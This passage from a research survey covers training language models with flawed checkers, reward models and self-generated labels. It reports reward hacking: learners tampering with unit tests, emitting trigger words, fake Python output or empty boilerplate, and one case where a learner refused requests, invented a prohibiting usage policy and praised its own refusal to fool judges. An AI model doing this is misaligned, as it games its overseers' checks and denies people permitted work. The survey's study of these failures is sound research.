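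Llama-3.1-8B was also much less tolerant of wrong marks. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0 when Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4 on average. They attribute the drop to the model's weaker reasoning, which the formula doesn't represent. I would be cautious about any general tolerance figure, since 44 of the survey's 46 studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

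How mistakes are distributed within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed all the marks in its group with probability f. Reversing a group turns every push into its exact opposite, so the average push is (1 − 2f) times the clean one. Random flips narrow the gap by the same factor in Angluin and Laird's result. Late in training, the model scored 0.890 with correct marks. Its score stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed and was two points lower at 30%. These estimates are fairly uncertain, and the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

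Reversing the marks on single answers did more damage than reversing whole groups. With 10% of answers reversed, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for 10% of groups and 0.884 for correct marks. One likely reason is that single reversals create a signal where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are right and the checker wrongly rejects one, that answer gets a push of −2.6 and the others get +0.4. Reversing the whole group leaves the marks equal, so no answer gets a push. Lv and colleagues had argued instead that reversing single answers would only slow learning. Plesner and colleagues did only two runs with single answers reversed, but they got a similar result with a second model.

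### Why the end point can still be lower

Training budgets are finite, so a model that learns more slowly often ends up worse. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B reached 93.5% accuracy after 500 steps with a perfect checker and 80.0% with one that rejected half of the right answers at random. For Qwen3-1.7B, the difference was only 1.5 points. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues found that randomly reversing the checker's verdicts led to losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, though part of the loss may come from a training setup that left out a common stabilising step.

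Longer training doesn't always help, because developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A lower J weakens the effect of the reward. Suppose the learner starts out wrong half the time, and the penalty is strong enough that a perfect checker would leave 7% of its answers wrong. With the checker from the worked example, the formula gives 18% wrong, however long training lasts.

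### Wrong answer keys

Even a checker that compares answers with a key perfectly gives wrong marks when the key is wrong. It makes the same mistakes on every pass through the data. For a question with a wrong key, it rejects every right answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches the key, so J for that question is the negative of the share of wrong answers that match.

This share is high when the key contains a mistake that the learner itself tends to make. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own wrong answers as the key. The model collected 149% more reward than with correct keys, because it already favoured the answers being rewarded. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower than with correct keys, and about the same as when the checker rewarded any answer in the right format. Across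 several maths benchmarks, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

Earlier work had reported a much smaller loss from training on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset and removed 16.4% of the keys because they appeared to be right. They also tried a method that corrects for random errors, but it didn't help even when they supplied the true error rate. The method assumes that every question is equally likely to be marked wrongly, which isn't true when some keys are wrong and others are right.

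One of their results doesn't fit the formula. A learner rarely matches a random number by chance, so a key of random numbers should have a J near 0 and do little harm. But the model trained on such keys ended well below its starting accuracy.

Wrong answer keys are common in real data. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found that 372 of them (62%) needed correction. They then trained five models on each version of the examples, original and corrected. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the originals.

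### Mistakes the learner can exploit

In all of these cases, the learner has no way to make the checker err more often. Egashira and colleagues studied what happens when it does. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and they planted one mistake at a time in an otherwise perfect checker. These are the accuracies after training:

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
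|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With "Certainly", the learner began its answers with the word but kept solving the problem. Soon nearly every answer passed, so the marks in each group were all the same, and learning stopped at whatever accuracy the learner had reached. With "python", it began to write what looked like Python code, followed by made-up output. The checker accepted these answers too, so the learner lost the arithmetic ability it had started with.

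J does not predict this collapse. A checker with the "python" mistake accepts every right answer, so its J is one minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which can't fall below 0. J starts close to 1 because the learner rarely writes the word at first. The theory treats all wrong answers to a question as equally likely to pass, but here wrong answers containing "python" always pass. Writing "python" is probably also easier to learn than getting the sums right, because the same word works for every question, while each sum has its own right answer.

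### Which triggers do damage

Egashira and colleagues name two properties that decide what a trigger does. One is how often the learner produces it before training. The other is its conditional advantage, which is the average push that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if those answers are right more often than others and negative if they are right less often. They trained OLMo3-7B with about sixty different three-word triggers, including these four:

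| Trigger | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common trigger with a negative advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by" as the trigger, the learner kept repeating the prompt and gave no answer. A rarer trigger with a similar advantage disappeared during training and did almost no harm. Triggers with a positive advantage spread along with correct answers, whether they started common or rare, and accuracy levelled off below the clean result.

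Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a rule that accuracy loss follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. The two factors matter together, but a strict product doesn't fit the four examples. "To the result" has the largest product but did far less damage than "reason step by". The products for the first two triggers differ by only a factor of two, yet one trigger left accuracy almost intact and the other destroyed it.

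At the start, most honest answers to these sums are wrong, so an answer with the trigger, which always passes, scores well above average. This advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at arithmetic. A common trigger can take over before then, while a rare one may not come up often enough to do so.

The same reasoning suggests why a trigger that is rewarded only some of the time is less dangerous. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded "python" half of the time, the learner didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. A wrong answer with the trigger gets an average reward of 0.5, so honest answers do better once more than half of them are right. If the trigger is always rewarded, honest answers can at best match that. When the trigger was rewarded 80% of the time, Qwen3-1.7B began to collapse, then started to recover after about 100 steps, but hadn't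 caught up by the end of training.

Training can't reinforce answers that a learner never gives, and this can also protect the learner from a checker's mistakes. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the planted mistake had no effect on it. But the checker that accepted nearly right numbers made this model collapse at most settings, whereas the two base models had only levelled off. A developer can't assume that a checker is safe for one learner because it was safe for another.

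The checker's error rate before training doesn't reliably predict the results either. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted numbers close to the right one and restricted it to accepting close numbers on one side only. The stricter checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. The researchers suggest that accepting errors on one side pushes the learner to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

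### Wrongly rejecting a kind of answer

Systematic false rejections did much less damage, because the learner could avoid them. When the checker rejected right answers that used a common formatting mark, both models dropped the mark and ended within half a point of the clean result. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the right ones. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models still learned the arithmetic, but it took them longer.

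So the learner can get around such a checker, though perhaps not in a way the developer would like. It can't if the checker rejects every answer in a subject, because then nothing it tries there earns a reward.

### The mistakes of ordinary checkers

Planted triggers are artificial. Real checkers that compare a final answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, such programs reject 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science, while at least 99% of the maths answers they accept are right. Most of the wrong rejections come from notation and formatting. Four versions of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in different ways.

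These rejections are harmful but fairly easy to correct. In one experiment described in the survey, Xu and colleagues had a small language model recheck only the rejected answers. This added about 6% to the time per training step and raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

Unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the outputs, mostly err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, the set of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used, accept 15.3% of the programs that a more thorough set of tests rejects, though on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. The survey also describes an attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attacker found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

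A learner may not exploit such gaps. In an experiment by C. Zhang that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete MBPP tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The amount of wrongly accepted code didn't grow over 800 steps, probably because each problem's tests have different gaps, so a wrong program that passes on one problem doesn't help on the next.

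Learners did exploit checkers when one trick worked on many problems. Helff and colleagues studied logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the rule gave the right label for each example. Trained models listed the labels instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, learners could overwrite the tests, and two of eight models learned to do so.

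A learner can pick up a way to cheat a checker by imitation, before reinforcement learning begins. Even if the cheating is rare in the imitated text, it can become the learner's main behaviour once the checker rewards it. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on another model's solutions, of which only 1.2% tampered with the tests. Two of the six began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true accuracy collapsed.

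Most mistakes made by language models used as judges are accepting wrong answers, and a short phrase can fool many of these models. They are therefore more like checkers with planted triggers than like an answer key.

### Using a correct checker part of the time

If a correct checker exists but is impractical to run on every step, a developer can use it for some steps and the faulty one for the rest. Egashira and colleagues found that using the correct checker on one step in ten turned most of the lasting losses into delays. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they needed it on every second step. With one step in ten, the learner still collapsed, but slightly more slowly.

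In most of these runs, the learner kept writing the trigger but also learned to solve the problem correctly in the same answer. The faulty checker then accepted every answer and had no further influence, so nearly all of the remaining improvement came from the steps that used the correct checker.

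## Reusing a reward model on a new or stronger learner

For tasks with no answer key or unit tests, such as giving advice, developers usually rely on a reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single score. It learns from comparisons in which a labeller, either a person or an AI model, chose the better of two answers. If R(A) and R(B) are its scores for two answers, the usual formula is

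P(the labeller prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the labeller prefers A, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Good comparisons are expensive, so a developer may use one reward model for several learners, or download a public one that does well on a benchmark. But a reward model learns from a particular set of answers. A new learner writes different ones, and any learner's answers change as it trains. The reward model may rank the new answers less accurately, or score them so similarly that the learner has little to learn from.

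### Correct rankings with scores too close together

Benchmarks usually rate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, and Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that this distance affects how fast a learner improves. For a given prompt, they define

reward variance = average of (R(y) − R̄)² over the answers y that the learner writes

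where R̄ is the learner's average score. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled answers. Answers that the learner almost never writes hardly count, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one learner and a low variance for another.

Suppose a learner writes four answers equally often, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | True value | Accurate model | Rough model |
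|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The accurate model ranks all six pairs correctly, but its reward variance is only 0.000125. The rough model gets two pairs wrong because it puts B last, and its variance is 0.157. If training follows the average score and each answer has its own adjustable weight, the true value initially rises 25 times as fast with the rough model, which strongly favours the best answer.

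The theorem by Razin and colleagues sets a lower limit on how long the average reward takes to rise by a fixed amount. The limit is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the learned score. The proof shows that low variance makes each update small and keeps the updates from growing quickly later.

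Some training methods divide each group's scores by their standard deviation, which undoes a uniform shrinkage. In the example, the accurate model would then be about 1.4 times as fast as the rough one. But real training estimates each update from a few sampled answers, so magnifying small score differences also magnifies the noise in these estimates. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that scaling up the rewards did not change the trends.

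Their main experiment used a high-quality reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained new reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the comparisons used answers from the learner, Pythia-2.8B, and how many used answers from other models. They also compressed ArmoRM's own scores without changing their order. These are the properties of some of the reward models, measured on a common scale:

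| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the learner's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the learner's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

A developer who tested these reward models only on other models' answers would choose the one trained on such answers, even though it was not much better than chance at ranking the learner's own answers.

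The compressed ArmoRM improved the learner more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward model worked better than ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could start to fall. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but slow to improve the learner, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy usually matters.

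In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several learners with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between learners. One reward model had the highest variance for every learner and produced the largest rise in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise as much.

### Reward models built from a different model

A reward model starts out as a language model, and the choice of that language model affects how well the reward model can be reused. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which a reward model mostly has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They first used 113 reward models to choose among 16 finished answers from one language model. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. This agrees with a proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly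 accurate reward model is always optimal for choosing among finished answers, where only the order of the scores matters.

Reinforcement learning gave a different picture. The learner, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training. These are some of the results:

| Reward model built from | Source of comparisons | Benchmark score | Learner after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's starting model | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 |
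| The learner's starting model | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| The learner's starting model | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the learner by 0.4 points, while one that scored 23 points lower on the benchmark improved it by 6.1. Prompts also mattered, since the learner trained on Tulu prompts and gained less from a reward model trained only on Skywork comparisons.

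Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a difference in later fine-tuning was enough to cause the problem. Low reward variance on the learner's answers is one possible explanation. The evidence covers only one learner and three reward models built from Llama Instruct, although the gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model. They recommend reusing a good reward model's recipe to train a new reward model for each learner.

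### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Suppose a reward model rewards both sound advice and a confident tone. At first the learner can improve both, and its answers get better. When the advice becomes hard to improve, the learner can still raise its score by sounding more confident, even where confidence isn't justified. The true reward then falls while the learned score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

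In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As learners trained to raise their scores from the smaller models, the gold score rose and then fell. Increasing the size of the smaller models delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and training them on more comparisons reduced it.

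In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. With judges that gave a score immediately, the gold score again began to fall as the training score rose.

Learners trained with judges that reasoned before scoring got very high gold scores, but they did it with a trick that also fooled the gold judge. They refused the request, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and added an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. With this trick, a Llama-3.1-8B learner won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues had already included a rule against manipulative answers in the judge's instructions.

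Tests on fixed answers did little to predict this result, because after fine-tuning the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree. The result also shows a weakness in experiments that use a model as the gold standard. Even if the gold score rises, someone still has to read the answers to check whether they improved.

### Stronger learners make less obvious mistakes

A more capable model's wrong solutions can be harder to detect, even when the model hasn't been trained against the judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other errors that were easy to see, while stronger models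 tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

Suppose the judge accepts every correct solution. If half of the weaker model's solutions are wrong and the judge rejects 68% of those, about 24% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If a tenth of the stronger model's solutions are wrong and the judge rejects 17% of those, about 8% of the accepted solutions are wrong, which is only slightly better than the 10% from accepting everything. In reinforcement learning, the judge's Youden index for the stronger model could not exceed 0.17.

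On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve them, but on hard maths problems it levelled off at about 65% (chance is 50%) as judges became more capable.

Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models, so their figures don't show how a judge's error rate changes while one learner trains. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues that comes closer to showing this. A learner trained on medical questions, and a judge marked its answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited, the share that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

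### Rewarding the look of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Such models could in principle catch an early mistake that the rest of the solution hides, but Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that the ones they tested were easy to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward.

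When a learner was trained with a process reward model from Skywork, its average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what was raising the score, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the learner's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. It had been 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The rest survived the rewording, but little of it can have come from better problem-solving, because accuracy stayed so low.

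A process reward model from Qwen gave each solution the score of its worst step. The learner trained on these scores soon answered every problem with the same sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step, and wrote nothing else. The sentence contains no mathematical error, so it got a perfect score. This reward model had previously withstood a direct attack, in which a program searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions.

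The learner was small and the problems were far too hard for it, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger learner might earn more reward by solving the problems than by taking the shortcut. But judges that score whole answers can cause the same kind of collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that when Li, Wu and Liu trained a learner on maths against a judge that answered yes or no, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of a learner's answers became the words "Thought Process:".

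### Which flaw a new learner will exploit

Like simpler checkers, a judge can be safe with one learner and not with another. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first flaw a learner will exploit from what they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the learner writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

Suppose each step has 256 answers. A learner writes a lone "{" in 0.5% of them, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so the exposure is about 1.2 accepted answers per step. The learner writes only "Thought process:" in another 2%, and the judge accepts this 60% of the time, so the exposure is about 3.1. The second pattern should take over first, even though the judge accepts "{" at a higher rate. A learner that produces the two patterns at different frequencies could exploit "{" first.

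Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 main runs with seven judges. In all 12 runs where a pattern took over, the first to do so was the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly. As with the planted triggers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the learner's starting habits mattered as much as the judge's flaws.

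The learner rarely wrote any of these patterns on its own (19 of 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning. Control runs without the planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A new learner could pick up such patterns from its earlier training data, and longer training might make rarer ones matter.

A judge's accuracy poorly predicted whether learners would exploit it. Fine-tuning one judge raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also raised the rate at which it accepted "{" from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, learners exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule to block the most likely pattern, exploitation still occurred, but later and through a different pattern.

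### What refreshing the reward model repairs

New comparisons of the current learner's answers can correct much of the mismatch. In the main experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained on the learner's own answers was 7 points more accurate at ranking those answers than the one trained on other models' answers, and it had twice the reward variance. The learner changes again as it trains, so developers often repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model, and training the learner.

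In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of iterated RLHF. Their learner had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the labeller, providing comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the learner had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, learners that restarted from the original model each time could move just as far without this collapse. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained with every method Wolf and colleagues used.

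Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the newest comparisons, or a constant-size sample from all rounds, helped less. Averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models was not much better than using the latest model. But with the larger reward models, averaging scores worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round. With pooling, training the reward model takes more compute every round.

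Updating the reward model did not reliably fix a learner that had already over-optimised. When Wolf and colleagues kept training the same learner from round to round, it got worse again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting each round from a blend of the learner's weights before and after the previous round gave steadier gains but could not recover the worst runs. Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice, but it discarded what the learner had gained.

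A refresh can also target known tricks. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned their judges on the strings that had fooled them. The fine-tuning cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers during a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

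The labeller's consistent mistakes carry over into every new reward model. Wolf and colleagues could not observe this, because their simulated labeller also defined the true reward, so each round added correct information. If real labellers prefer confident answers, right or wrong, each round of comparisons will contain that preference, and pooling the rounds will only add more examples of it. Liu and colleagues trained their judges on the gold judge's reasoning, and the trick that fooled those judges also fooled the gold judge.

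A better judge doesn't correct a flawed description of what to reward, either. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong judge applied the criteria more reliably. Yet when other judges compared the answers without the list of criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

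## What happens when a model trains on its own earlier outputs

In iterated RLHF, each round brings in new comparisons from a labeller. A developer who has no labeller can use the learner's own previous version as the helper:

1. The current model writes several answers to each problem.
2. A filter keeps some of the answers and discards the rest.
3. The model, or a fresh copy of the original model, trains on the answers that remain.
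4. The newly trained model writes the answers for the next round.

Methods for training a model on its own outputs differ mainly in how they filter those outputs. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) keeps a worked solution only if its final answer matches a known one. For code, a developer can run each program and keep those that pass their tests. When there are no known answers or tests, the model can answer a question several times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. Test-time reinforcement learning (Zuo et al., 2025) instead rewards the model for matching the most common answer.

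Unlike known answers or program tests, a vote among the model's own answers adds no outside information, so the quality of the resulting labels depends entirely on how the model's errors are distributed.

### How one round's errors determine the next round's

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the wrong one with probability e. A vote over three samples picks the wrong answer when two or three of them are wrong:

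next error = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

If the next model gives each answer as often as such votes would pick it, this is its error on the question, and the formula applies again. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time yields 64.8% correct labels, while one that it gets right 40% of the time yields 35.2%. Repetition drives the two apart:

| Round | Right answers, first question | Right answers, second question |
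|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 2.8% |

The formula leaves error rates of 0, ½ and 1 unchanged, so these are its fixed points. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies a small deviation by the formula's slope there, 6e(1 − e). The slope is 0 at 0 and 1, so small deviations die out and these points are stable. At ½ the slope is 1.5, so small deviations grow by half each round and the point is unstable. This makes ½ the threshold for the starting error rate, because repeated rounds move a rate below ½ toward 0 and a rate above ½ toward 1.

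Average accuracy can hide this. If the model starts with a 60% chance of answering correctly on 70% of the questions and a 40% chance on the other 30%, its average accuracy rises from 54% to 70%, but it ends up always wrong on the second group. Ten samples from the original model would have included a right answer to a question in that group more than 99% of the time.

With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win the vote, as with the noisy labels discussed at the start. If a wrong answer is more common, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

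### Voting in real training

Reinforcement learning on a majority vote has the same threshold. For three samples and two answers, Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derived the average push on the log-odds of an answer with probability p:

average push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is also how much the voting formula changes p in one round. It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below.

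Close to the threshold, chance can decide the outcome. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three language models on multiple-choice questions with ten options, and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95% probability. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, none of 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer. Usually the two leading answers started with similar probabilities, and a few early samples could determine which one won. In a simulated example with two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time. The right answer can therefore win from second place or lose from first place.

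Training on one question also affects the model's answers to others, because the questions share the same weights. When Hwang and colleagues trained a model on 64 questions together, the initially most common answer prevailed on 68% of them, compared with 83% without that sharing. In more extreme cases, a model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. Ding cites work by He and colleagues in which training on up to 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more consistently went wrong.

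Ding explains the collapse as a race between two processes. Weights that matter for only one problem get a signal only when that problem comes up, so individual answers settle more slowly as the number of problems grows. Weights that shift all answers the same way, such as toward a particular number, get a signal from every problem. A larger training set therefore gives this shared shift more time to grow before the individual answers settle. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, Ding's predictions from the untrained network underestimated how often collapse would happen.

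Developers sometimes add a bonus for rare answers to keep the model from settling too soon. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove that a bonus that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but cannot correct a wrong majority, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. On the MATH-500 benchmark, a suitable bonus prevented collapse and kept more right answers among the samples, but it lowered accuracy on a single attempt.

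Another remedy is to ignore weak majorities. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that the chance that the most common answer was right fell almost linearly as fewer samples agreed on it. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore withholds the positive label when the leading answer has little support or only a narrow lead. This removes many bad labels, but not those where the model is consistently wrong. For those, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight to answers that pass a check with external tools.

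### Filters that use outside information

A checker changes the arithmetic. If the next model gives right and wrong answers in the proportions that the filter let through, then

next odds of a right answer = current odds × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by 9, so the model's accuracy on a question rises from 1% to 8%, then 45%, then 88%. As in reinforcement learning with random mistakes, the model improves if J is positive and it writes a right answer at least occasionally, with no minimum starting accuracy beyond that.

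But the ratio can differ between kinds of error. If the checker accepts one kind of wrong answer every time, the ratio for that kind is 0.9/1, and right answers slowly lose ground to it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) separates the errors a checker can detect, d, from those it can't, b:

next d = (1 − c) × d

next b = b − γ × (fall in d) + α × b

Here c is the share of detectable errors that each round corrects, γ is how far the correction carries over to undetectable errors, and α is how strongly wrongly accepted answers reinforce themselves when reused as labels. Suppose detectable errors start at d = 20%, undetectable errors start at b = 10%, and c = 0.5. With γ and α at zero, total error falls from 30% to 20%, 15% and 12.5% over three rounds, but never below 10%. If α is 0.05, undetectable errors grow to nearly 15% after eight rounds. The model assumes that the checker's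 blind spot stays fixed, which is its least realistic assumption according to the paper.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the strictness of the filter matters. They trained Qwen3-14B to write complete video-game projects from short descriptions, starting with 111 reference projects. In each round, the model wrote projects, and a strict filter kept only those that a game engine could launch without errors. They added these to the reference projects and trained again from the original model. They tested the model on four types of game that were absent from training.

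| Data added to the reference projects | Projects that launched cleanly |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Own projects, strict filter, round 1 | 13.6% |
| Own projects, strict filter, round 2 | 30.9% |
| Own projects, strict filter, round 3 | 42.2% |
| Own projects, lenient filter, round 1 | 8.6% |
| Copies of reference projects | 5.6% |

The lenient filter opened each project but ignored programming errors. It accepted 887 of 888 projects, but only 73 of those would have passed the strict filter. When the number of projects from each filter was the same, training on the lenient filter's projects erased the first round's gain. The loop with the strict filter had outside signals from the game engine and from the reference projects, which stayed in the training data throughout.

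A project can launch without being the game that someone asked for. A separate judge that played no part in training counted the projects that both launched and matched their description. These rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 over the three rounds, a smaller gain than the launch rate suggests. Among projects that launched, the share that matched their description appears to have fallen from over half to about a third, so the loop improved launching, which the filter measured, more than it improved matching.

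Zhou and colleagues then used programming problems with unit tests to vary the share of correct programs in the training data, keeping the number of programs the same. Accuracy on new problems rose by 7.4 points when all the programs were correct, 5.4 when three-quarters were, 3.6 when half were and 1.9 when a quarter were. The gain was roughly proportional to the share of correct programs.

Wrongly rejecting correct programs had almost no effect on accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues hid three-quarters of the correct programs for each problem but drew the same number of training examples from the remaining correct ones, accuracy changed by 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the programs with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. A rejected program is left out of the training set, and another correct one can take its place.

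In reinforcement learning, a false rejection does more harm, because training then pushes the model away from a correct answer. With a perfect checker, 69.6% of the programs the learner wrote in training were correct, compared with 60.8% when the checker rejected a quarter of the correct ones. A developer can use a very strict checker to filter training data, but the same checker may be a poor choice as a reward.

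### Problems learned and problems lost

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through three rounds of self-training. In each round, they gave Qwen3-8B a new set of 256 maths problems and fine-tuned it on its own solutions, using either those that matched the known answer, as in STaR, or those that agreed with the majority of eight samples. They tested it on 1,163 other problems, chosen because the model solved them about half the time.

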